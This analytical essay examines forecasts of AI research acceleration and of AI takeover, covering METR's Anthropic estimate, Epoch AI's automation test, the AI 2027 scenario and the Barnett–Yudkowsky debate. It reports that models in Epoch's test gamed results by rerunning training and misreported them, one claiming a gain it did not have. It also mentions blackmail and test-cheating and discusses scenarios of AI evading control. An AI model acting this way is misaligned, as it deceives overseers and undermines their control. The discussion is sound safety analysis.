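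| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

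The last row forecasts a harder milestone than the first three, because replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers. Eli Lifland's forecast therefore changed more than it appears to have. If the harder milestone is likely in 2027, the easier one should be no later, so Lifland's date for the Automated Coder must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months. The August and November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, so a legal pause would not prove them wrong.

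*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) bases the April revision on both measurement and judgement. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's revised tasks and newer models. He also cut the 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the shorter horizon alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change.

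In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Several simpler methods also pointed to dates between 2027 and mid-2028. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

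### What the revisions can show

Forecasters may have been right to change their minds when the evidence changed, and sceptics may also be right that this record proves nobody can forecast such dates. A weather forecaster who gives the usual chance of rain for a day three weeks ahead, then revises it sharply in the last week, has made no mistake, because that day's weather could not be predicted so early.

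Forecasters who expect to raise a probability next month should raise it now, so their past revisions should not predict their next ones. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they are updating too slowly. This rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose an event always has a 10% chance of happening in the coming year. Its median date is always 6.6 years away, so each year that passes without the event moves the median a year later, even though the forecaster has made no error.

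Forecasters can also react too strongly. If someone initially gives an event probability p and updates correctly until the outcome is known, the squares of the changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For p = 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and then to 60% has already reached 0.27, and the final move to 0 or 100% will add at least 0.16. One such case could be bad luck, but many would show that the forecaster was reacting to noise.

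The AI Futures record is too short to show that any of its forecasters fail these tests. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time even if each direction were equally likely. The other members' revisions add little, since they are based on the same evidence and much of the same model. The 4% surprise is more worrying, because it suggests that the model's range of possible futures was too narrow.

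The date would prove predictable only if forecasters revised it less as it approached and the event fell inside most of the ranges they had published earlier. So far the ranges have been too wide to guide most decisions. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Their upper bounds were four decades apart, even though the two had worked on the same model for months.

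## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research?

The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026 mainly because of one estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AI does a growing share of AI research, so better systems speed up the work that produces better systems. This makes a growth rate from the years when people did all of that work a poor guide to future progress. Climate scientists mostly avoid this problem because the weather doesn't change the outside forces that drive the climate. A hot July in Stockholm, for example, doesn't change how high the sun climbs the next year.

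### The simplest model of the feedback

A single equation captures the idea:

dA/dt = c · A^p

Here A is the level of AI technology, c sets the pace at the start, and p measures how strongly the present level affects further progress. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the pace, so A grows exponentially. If p is below 1, A still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is above 1, percentage growth speeds up as A rises, and A reaches infinity at a definite time:

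t* = A(0)^(1−p) / (c(p − 1))

This follows because A^(1−p) falls at the constant rate c(p − 1), and A becomes infinite when A^(1−p) reaches zero. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing it for self-improving AI, in 1985. The table starts from A = 1, with c = 1 per year.

| p | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
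| 0.9 | 6.2 | 58 | never |
| 1 | 7.4 | 148 | never |
| 1.05 | 8.2 | 315 | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12.9 | infinite | 5 years |

A forecaster with two years of data could not tell which of the first four rows applied. After two years, those rows differ by a factor of only 1.5, while the usual range for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, threefold to sixfold, amounts to a factor of four over the same period.

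The model is far less sensitive to its starting state than to p. With p = 1.1, raising A(0) by 10% brings forward the date when A becomes infinite by five weeks, while raising p by 10% brings it forward by more than five years. A run that starts slightly ahead follows the same curve and reaches each level slightly sooner, whereas two runs of Lorenz's equations that start close together soon diverge. The difficulty is therefore uncertainty about p, not chaos. It is similar to not knowing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and measuring today's AI more exactly would not remove it.

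Theory can't determine p either, because p depends on the difference between two opposing effects. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, the pace is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 if research compute stays fixed. Suppose AI supplies labour in proportion to A, but improvements get harder to find as A rises, which divides the pace by A^β. Then p = 1 + 0.55 − β. Growth explodes if β is 0.45 and is slower than exponential if β is 0.65. Nobody has measured β for AI research done mostly by AI.

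No real quantity becomes infinite. Chips, electricity and time for experiments are all limited, and the easiest improvements run out. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape, typically long before it would reach infinity, but they say nobody knows when this will happen in AI research. Multiplying the right side of the equation by (1 − A/K) adds a ceiling at K. With p = 1.1, the growth rates under ceilings of a thousand and a million differ by less than 1% in the first two years, although the final levels differ by a factor of a thousand.

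### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate that changed the forecasts comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, for roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

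METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the METR team was not unanimous. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

Part of the evidence is a version of Epoch AI's capability scale that Anthropic maintains. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow period before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look larger.

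Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the older scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration did not happen.

METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Another said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them.

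In informal polls, staff also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and framing. People who have just received a better model also tend to think of the tasks it speeds up most, and may overlook the slower tasks that now take up most of their day.

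Outsiders cannot check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR could state its main conclusions and report where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised them.

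In August, Anthropic's public risk report put AI's speed-up of research at less than a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecaster who relied on published figures would have received the number late, and it was probably too low.

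### From one faster year to an explosion

A doubled rate of progress looks like what the equation gives for p above 1. If growth really is hyperbolic, the time left can be worked out from the speed-up alone, without knowing p or c. The percentage growth rate is then inversely proportional to the time remaining before t*. If the rate has risen by a factor k over a period T, the time remaining is

T / (k − 1)

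October 2026 is about 22 months after the middle of METR's reference period. Suppose also that a fixed gain on the capability scale means multiplying A by a fixed factor. With METR's central estimate of k = 2, the infinite point then comes another 22 months later, in August 2028. With k = 3 it comes in September 2027, and with k = 1.3 in late 2032.

These dates are useful only for showing how little we know. METR's range for the present speed-up spans little more than a factor of two, but it produces dates up to five years apart. The calculation also assumes that feedback caused the entire change and will continue in the same way. If progress instead sped up once and then stayed at the faster rate, the same measurements would imply no explosion.

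Growth can accelerate without any feedback. AI companies' revenue pays for more chips, which forms a second feedback loop. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies start at equal size and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, though neither company has sped up. This acceleration ends once the faster company makes up most of the total.

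### A test without human researchers

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make a research advance on its own. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing each on a graphics chip and asked each to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

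Judged generously, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company using such work would need people to check every result.

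Newer models fell short of the original SDPO result even though they had probably been trained on the paper and showed signs of remembering it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments.

The test covers only one discovery, SDPO. Many human teams with the same budget would probably also have failed to match it, since journals and conferences mostly publish the attempts that worked. To judge the models fairly, we would need to know how often human teams succeed. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models of a year earlier would have.

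The result is also compatible with METR's, because AI that fails at whole projects can still double the pace of the people who use it. Epoch AI asked what AI can do without researchers, while METR estimated how much faster researchers progress with it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change.

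### Experiments, compute and judgement

Sceptics about an explosion argue that faster AI will leave the slowest parts of research as slow as they are now. Suppose a project spends half its time on coding, which AI makes 12 times faster, and half on training runs, which AI does not shorten. It then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or 54%, of its former time, so it runs 1.85 times as fast. That would reconcile the staff's 12 with METR's 2. In general the speed-up is

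1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that AI shortens and s is how much faster it makes that part. If f stays at one half, even infinitely fast coding gives only a factor of two, and the effect is nearly used up. If AI comes to shorten 90% of the work, the limit is ten. A measured doubling is consistent with both.

Estimates based on the volume of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, combined the eightfold figure with standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. The conclusion holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with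 both the modelling and the conclusion.

Scarce compute would limit progress less if extra research labour can partly replace extra experiments. In Tadepalli's model, ten times as much research labour on the same chips makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. In the model of a project with fixed training runs, no amount of labour more than doubles the speed. The two models fit a modest speed-up about equally well but give different forecasts for full automation, when AI labour would be plentiful and chips would not. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. That finding is about present conditions, and the analysis behind it is redacted.

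The remaining candidate is judgement about which questions to pursue and which results to believe. Researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. In ordinary work, too, none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

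Fast experiments can make up for some lack of judgement. A team that can test ten ideas in a week has less need to guess which one is best, as the Anthropic researcher described. But ten tests use more compute than one, so weak judgement makes a shortage of chips worse. Testing also helps less when the result is hard to grade.

### The sign, the size and the later course

The safest of these claims is that AI now speeds up AI research. Every version of METR's benchmark analysis showed faster progress than before, and interviews suggest a plausible cause. Checking misleading results takes time, but it would cancel the speedup only if it took up all the time that AI saves.

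How much AI speeds up AI research has been hard to predict even a year ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Their forecasts had the right direction but were probably too low. Even in hindsight, the best estimate made with inside access ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody can yet score such forecasts precisely.

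Forecasts of what happens after full automation have much weaker support. In some economic models, many years of progress happen within months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even if those dates prove right, they don't show how fast progress would be afterwards. That depends on p and on the ceiling, and data from a period when people still made the important decisions are little help in estimating either. Genewein and colleagues warn that with growth of this kind, the median forecast may give decision-makers very little information.

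Planners can agree in advance on what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues propose reconsidering any plan built on slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Measuring that share requires a list of the tasks that make up AI research. Epoch AI has drafted a list of over sixty, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

The growth rate is another check. If METR's doubling marks hyperbolic growth, the rate should double again in half the time, reaching four times its old level by about September 2027, unless Anthropic deliberately slows down. If the doubling was a one-time increase, the rate will still be about twice its old level then. A fourfold rate would be easy to detect on a good scale, but Anthropic's benchmarks are already running out of difficult tasks, and the company decides how much of the evidence to publish.

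## Can an AI takeover be predicted if the path to it cannot?

Much of the worry about a sudden speed-up in AI research is that it would lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control of the world and people could not take it back. Someone predicting a takeover can describe the path to it, including which company builds the system, how it escapes control and what happens next, or can claim only that a takeover will happen, without saying how or when.

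A detailed story of how an AI takeover would happen is about as likely to come true as a forecast of the weather on one particular day years ahead. People disagree much more about whether anyone can project the outcome the way scientists project the climate.

### A story with ten steps

The best-known story is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as AI agents do more and more of its research. China steals one of the models in early 2027. By that autumn, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly pursuing its own goals. The researchers' suspicions leak to the press, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, the committee does, and later models win the trust of governments before killing almost everyone with biological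 weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down, and a small group of people stays in control.

Suppose a story of an AI takeover has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty steps it is about 1%. So even a well-informed author can't write a long, detailed story that will probably come true.

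Details can still make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. The typical answer was 0.14%. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The typical answer was 0.47%, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone.

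The low probability of one story is little evidence that a takeover is unlikely. If there were 40 separate routes to a takeover, each with a 1% chance, and at most one could happen, the chance of a takeover would be 40%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and ignoring the other ways to reach it.

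### What an unlikely path is good for

Climate scientists also work with single paths whose probability they do not know. In 2018, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defined a *storyline* as a physically self-consistent sequence of events, past or possible, with no probability attached in advance. Researchers can take a storm that once flooded a valley and simulate it again over a sea 2 °C warmer. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so if the winds stay the same, the storm brings roughly 14% more rain. Engineers can then check whether the dikes would hold, even if nobody knows how often such a storm will come.

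*AI 2027* can serve a similar purpose. A month-by-month account requires figures for chips, budgets and research speed that fit together, and critics can check whether they do. The story also shows where decisions would matter. In October 2027 the committee needs to know whether Agent-4 is trustworthy and has no good way to find out. A government that takes this possibility seriously could arrange independent testing in advance, whether the story's probability is 11% or 1%.

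The comparison has limits. A simulated storm obeys known physical laws at every step, which rules out many impossible storylines. No comparable laws determine whether a model trained like Agent-4 would develop hidden goals, so a story about AI can be coherent and still describe something impossible. Climate scientists also usually compare several storylines, whereas one vivid story can make readers forget the alternatives. *AI 2027* put dates on its events, so many people read it as a forecast, although Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028.

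### How the scenario has done so far

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario, AI 2027. Progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it judged most of the other predictions to be on track. AI 2027 predicted that the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, by mid-2025. The best real models had reached about 75% that August. In the scenario, the public model of the fictional company OpenBrain at the end of 2025 had been trained with 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as the largest real training run that Epoch AI knows of.

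At 65% of the predicted pace, events take about 1.5 times as long to arrive as predicted. The scenario's superhuman programmer appears in March 2027, 23 months after publication, so at the slower pace it would appear after 35 months, in March 2028.

Events in 2026 have been closer to the scenario. In the scenario, AI roughly doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress around the end of that year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also a doubling, though it covered progress from all causes, not only AI. The scenario had looked too fast a few months earlier, but it now looks roughly right on the quantity that matters most to its plot.

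This is a respectable record for trends, but it is no evidence about who ends up in control. The two endings share every event up to October 2027, so the accuracy of the earlier predictions cannot show which ending is more likely.

### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't try to predict the path to an AI takeover. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) distinguishes hard calls, which nobody can make reliably, from easy calls, which anyone with the right knowledge can make. For example, someone with one ticket for next week's lottery can be almost sure of losing without being able to predict the winning numbers. We can predict that an ice cube will melt within ten minutes in hot water, though not where each of its molecules will end up. Someone who plays chess against the program Stockfish can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict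 its moves.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is hard to predict when and how a catastrophe would happen, but easy to predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, it is safe to predict that a given ticket will lose, because the draw is fair and all but one of the roughly 14 million possible draws make it lose. To apply this argument to AI, someone would have to show that nearly all the goals an AI might acquire are deadly, and that training selects among them roughly as randomly as a lottery draws numbers. Critics mostly attack the second assumption, since developers choose the training data and the behaviour they reward.

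The ice cube melts because heat flows from warm things to cold ones until the temperatures are equal. Its shape and starting position affect only how long this takes.

With chess, the prediction is based on a measured difference in skill. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

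The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best people, which gives the programs an expected score of 99%. The formula for the expected score uses only the players' ratings, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can make the same forecast as a grandmaster.

### The climate analogy on trial

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. When MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy on the forum LessWrong, commenters debated the comparison with climate and whether end states are easier to predict than paths.

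Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, opened the debate. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless there was a global pause, and he put it below 20% himself. He complained that they rarely predicted anything that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could test their theory in time. Yudkowsky's answer was that "predicting endpoints is easier than predicting intermediate points". Barnett called this a cop-out because intermediate points are usually easier to predict.

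Another commenter found nothing unusual in Yudkowsky's claim, since scientists can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 but can't forecast the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that forecasting the weather means predicting single values, while projecting the climate means predicting averages. He said Yudkowsky's claim was more like saying that the climate of 2040 is less predictable than the climate of 2100, which he considered false.

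This describes Lorenz's distinction correctly, and climate projections don't become more reliable the further ahead they extend. An AI takeover would be a single event, and it would be easy to predict only if its probability were close to 0 or 100%. The comparison with climate gives no reason to expect a probability that extreme.

On the related question of testing, another commenter in the discussion argued that a theory of AI takeover need not answer every question about the years before the takeover, but should answer some. People who project the climate of 2100 can't say whether it will rain tomorrow, but they almost always have projections for 2040 and 2070 too, and it would be suspicious if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it on the way, even without knowing its colour.

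The history of flight suggests that people can sometimes predict a technology before they know how to build it, even if they can't predict how it will be used. As one participant pointed out, Leonardo da Vinci expected people to fly because birds do, centuries before anyone had a working design, and early designs with birdlike wings turned out to be wrong. He could infer from birds that flight was possible, but not whether aircraft would mostly carry passengers or bombs. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be odd if they were the best possible. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but said that this was very different from giving extinction a probability above 80%.

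In the best counterexample to Barnett's claim about 2040 and 2100, a commenter cited a projection that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, would collapse before 2095, with a median date of 2050. The commenter first called this system the Gulf Stream, which is smaller, but accepted a correction. On these figures, the circulation has about a 60% chance of still flowing in 2040 but more than a 95% chance of having stopped by 2100, so its state in 2100 is easier to predict.

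The example refutes a general rule that nearer states are always more predictable. But the forecast for 2100 depends on the current collapsing at all. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that the current would not collapse abruptly before 2100. If it is right, the state in 2100 is still fairly predictable, but the current will be flowing rather than stopped. The forecast of collapse also implies a 40% chance that the current stops by 2040.

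A single radioactive atom is a clearer example. If its half-life is one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. Physicists know the half-life because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms. The chance of an AI takeover can't be estimated this way, because nobody has observed a civilisation build a superintelligence.

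Other commenters doubted that anyone can predict the climate of 2100, since it depends on yearly emissions, inventions such as nuclear fusion, and whether AI destroys the world first. Climate scientists would largely agree, which is why they publish conditional forecasts. The figure Barnett attributed to people at MIRI is also conditional, because it assumes no global pause.

### Can events before a takeover test the theory?

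A theory that makes no predictions about the present cannot gain support from present events. One participant in the debate made this objection to MIRI's researchers, who seemed to have grown more confident over the years. The participant argued that if observations had raised their confidence, different observations would have lowered it, and the researchers should be able to say which ones. Another replied that people can also learn by reasoning, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem without observing anything new.

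Kokotajlo, whose views on AI resemble a milder version of MIRI's, asked whether Barnett would make the same complaint about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions for the next several years. Kokotajlo later wrote under MIRI's post that "unfalsifiable" describes a pair of theories that make the same predictions up to some date. Before that date, events cannot support one theory over the other, so someone who rejects one as unfalsifiable must have other reasons for preferring the other.

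This is a fair answer when both theories do make the same predictions. It does not excuse a theory that its supporters would have kept whatever happened. Such a theory rules out nothing, whereas a rival that rules out some events could have been proved wrong and deserves credit when those events do not happen.

After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) renewed the accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which compares the book's method to theology. They have a stake in the matter, because they founded Mechanize and, as they note at the start, critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. They argue that a theory about today's training methods should predict something about today's models. Millions of people use these models every day in situations the training data did not cover, and almost nobody catches one plotting to kill everyone.

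Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that a chatbot's friendliness proves little, because its developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They say many motives could explain the cookies, but poisoning is implausible without specific evidence.

The two sides disagree about how strongly the pessimists' theory predicted today's cooperative models, and Bayes' rule shows why that matters. Suppose someone is equally confident in two theories. The first, that AI will turn against people once it is strong enough, implied a 70% chance that today's models would seem cooperative, and its rival implied 95%. Seeing cooperative models lowers confidence in the first theory from 50% to 42%. If the first theory had also implied 95%, confidence would stay at 50%. The evidence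 therefore counts against the pessimists' theory only if they should have expected less cooperation than they got, as Barnett and colleagues allege. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had always fitted the new evidence. The essay leaves open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to conflict with anything. The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides had written down their probabilities ten years ago.

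The book's website also lists misbehaviour in real models, including blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human.

Readers who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be a disaster too. They objected that some dangerous behaviour will not appear until models are capable of it, so its absence now is weak evidence. They also said that critics dismiss experiments that do produce such behaviour as artificial. The objection about timing is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. It would help if the theory's supporters said at what level of ability the behaviour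 should start to appear.

The most important disagreement in the essay is about how much developers can learn from practice before AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares see a sharp line between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that could, and think that safety methods tested before that line must work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle range. They say Microsoft is already in it, because nobody could easily shut the company down, but it can't take over the world. If AI passes through that range slowly, developers can find and correct faults, as carmakers did.

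How long the middle range lasts depends partly on how fast AI speeds up its own development, and current data are not enough to determine that. It also matters whether moderately powerful systems have faults similar to those of the most powerful ones.

### If the end state is an equilibrium

An end state may be predictable because the system moves towards it from almost any starting point, as when ice melts in hot water. Barnett accepted this for chemical reactions, where theory and experiment both show that the mixture will settle. He had seen no comparable argument that the world will settle into one particular state after AGI, regardless of how people develop AGI. He added that even a good argument for some equilibrium would still leave a need for evidence that humans are dead in it.

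Competition could push everyone to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase may lose to one that does not, and countries may face similar pressure from their rivals. If so, machines would end up making most decisions in many possible futures. Barnett expects something like this, and compares it to handing control to our children. People who forecast that AI will hold most of the power can therefore still disagree widely about whether humans survive.

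Barnett also relies on a possible equilibrium, in which many agents continue to compete after AGI. He expects this because no single agent has ever gained control of the whole world, however powerful its technology. He mentions humanity's dominance over other animals as a plausible exception, but that exception is awkward for his argument because the fear is that AI will dominate people in the same way.

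To support this kind of claim, a forecaster would need to show that very different starting conditions lead to the same result, and identify the cause. This can't be assumed, since even a run of Lorenz's three equations with weaker heating can settle into either of two steady states, depending on where it starts. Historians could study whether competition has led armies and companies to give up human control, and how often laws stopped it. Simulations could help too, but only if their rules capture the pressures on real institutions.

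### If the claim is about skill

The comparison with Stockfish requires less knowledge of the future, because it does not matter how the game unfolds, but it assumes that humans and AIs are playing a game. Barnett asked why creating AGI should mean playing a zero-sum game against it, why all of humanity should count as one player and all AIs as the other, and whether the AI would want to win. "Winning" might mean killing everyone, or just ending up with more resources.

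The outcome also depends on the starting position. A strong chess player who starts with an extra queen can beat a program that would otherwise win every game. At the start of a conflict with AI, people would hold nearly all the computer chips, factories and weapons, though they might hand many of them over before they noticed any conflict.

The 99% in chess comes from ratings based on many thousands of games under fixed rules. The nearest equivalent for AI would be repeated tests in which a model tries to get past human overseers and monitoring software, with different gaps in ability between the two sides. If the model's success rate rose steadily with the gap, a forecaster could extrapolate it, at least for contests similar to the tests. The tests would not show whether AI systems will have goals that people need to resist. That requires evidence about how training shapes goals, which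 is the point on which Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares.

### If it only has to happen once

An end state can also become likely over time without an equilibrium or a contest. If an event that nobody can undo has some chance of happening each year, it will probably happen eventually. A 2% yearly chance of takeover compounds to 64% over 50 years and 98% over 200.

This argument is incomplete because a secure outcome, such as a reliable way to control AI that everyone adopts, might end the danger first. Suppose that, as long as neither event has happened, a takeover has a 2% chance each year and a secure outcome has a 6% chance. The chance that neither happens in 50 years is then 0.92⁵⁰, or about 2%, so the chance that one of them happens is about 98%. A takeover accounts for 2/(2 + 6), or 25%, of those cases, and a secure outcome for the other 75%.

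| Yearly chance of takeover | Yearly chance of secure outcome | One or the other within 50 years | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 98% | 25% |
| 6% | 2% | 98% | 75% |
| 1% | 6% | 97% | 14% |
| 4% | 6% | 99% | 40% |
| 2% | 0% | 64% | 100% |

Swapping the two chances leaves the 98% unchanged but reverses the split. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain that the matter will be settled within 50 years and have very little idea how. In public arguments, people can easily confuse the claim that it will be settled with a claim about how, because "this cannot go on for ever" sounds like a prediction of disaster.

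The years before the event do not help forecasters choose between the first two rows. In both, a year in which nothing happens has a probability of 92%, so any number of quiet years leaves the odds between them unchanged. These two theories are unfalsifiable in Kokotajlo's sense until one of the events occurs. To tell them apart earlier, forecasters need other evidence, such as how often AI systems nearly escape control and how quickly safety methods improve compared with the abilities they have to contain. Even then, they must judge how near misses relate to an actual takeover, and experts and experienced forecasters still disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

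The yearly chance of takeover can also change over time. If it starts at 2% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the total chance over all future time is only about 18%, even if no secure outcome ever arrives. Barnett and colleagues hope that repeated testing and correction will achieve roughly this. If more capable systems raise the chance each year instead, the total climbs faster than in the table. Anyone who says that a takeover is bound to happen eventually has to explain why the yearly chance will not keep falling.

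The same arithmetic shows what a pause in AI development could do. A ten-year pause that stopped progress towards both outcomes would delay them but leave the chance of takeover at 25%. Barnett expects something close to this, since he thinks a pause would mainly delay the adoption of AI and do little for safety. But suppose the pause removed the danger of takeover while safety research continued, with its 6% yearly chance of success. The chance of reaching a secure outcome during the pause would then be 46%, and the overall chance of takeover would fall to about 13%. A commenter on MIRI's post similarly asked what the extra time was for, arguing that the work that needs the time must be judged by its speed relative to AI. The commenter found nothing in the post about what that work was, or whether speeding it up would be easier than slowing AI down.

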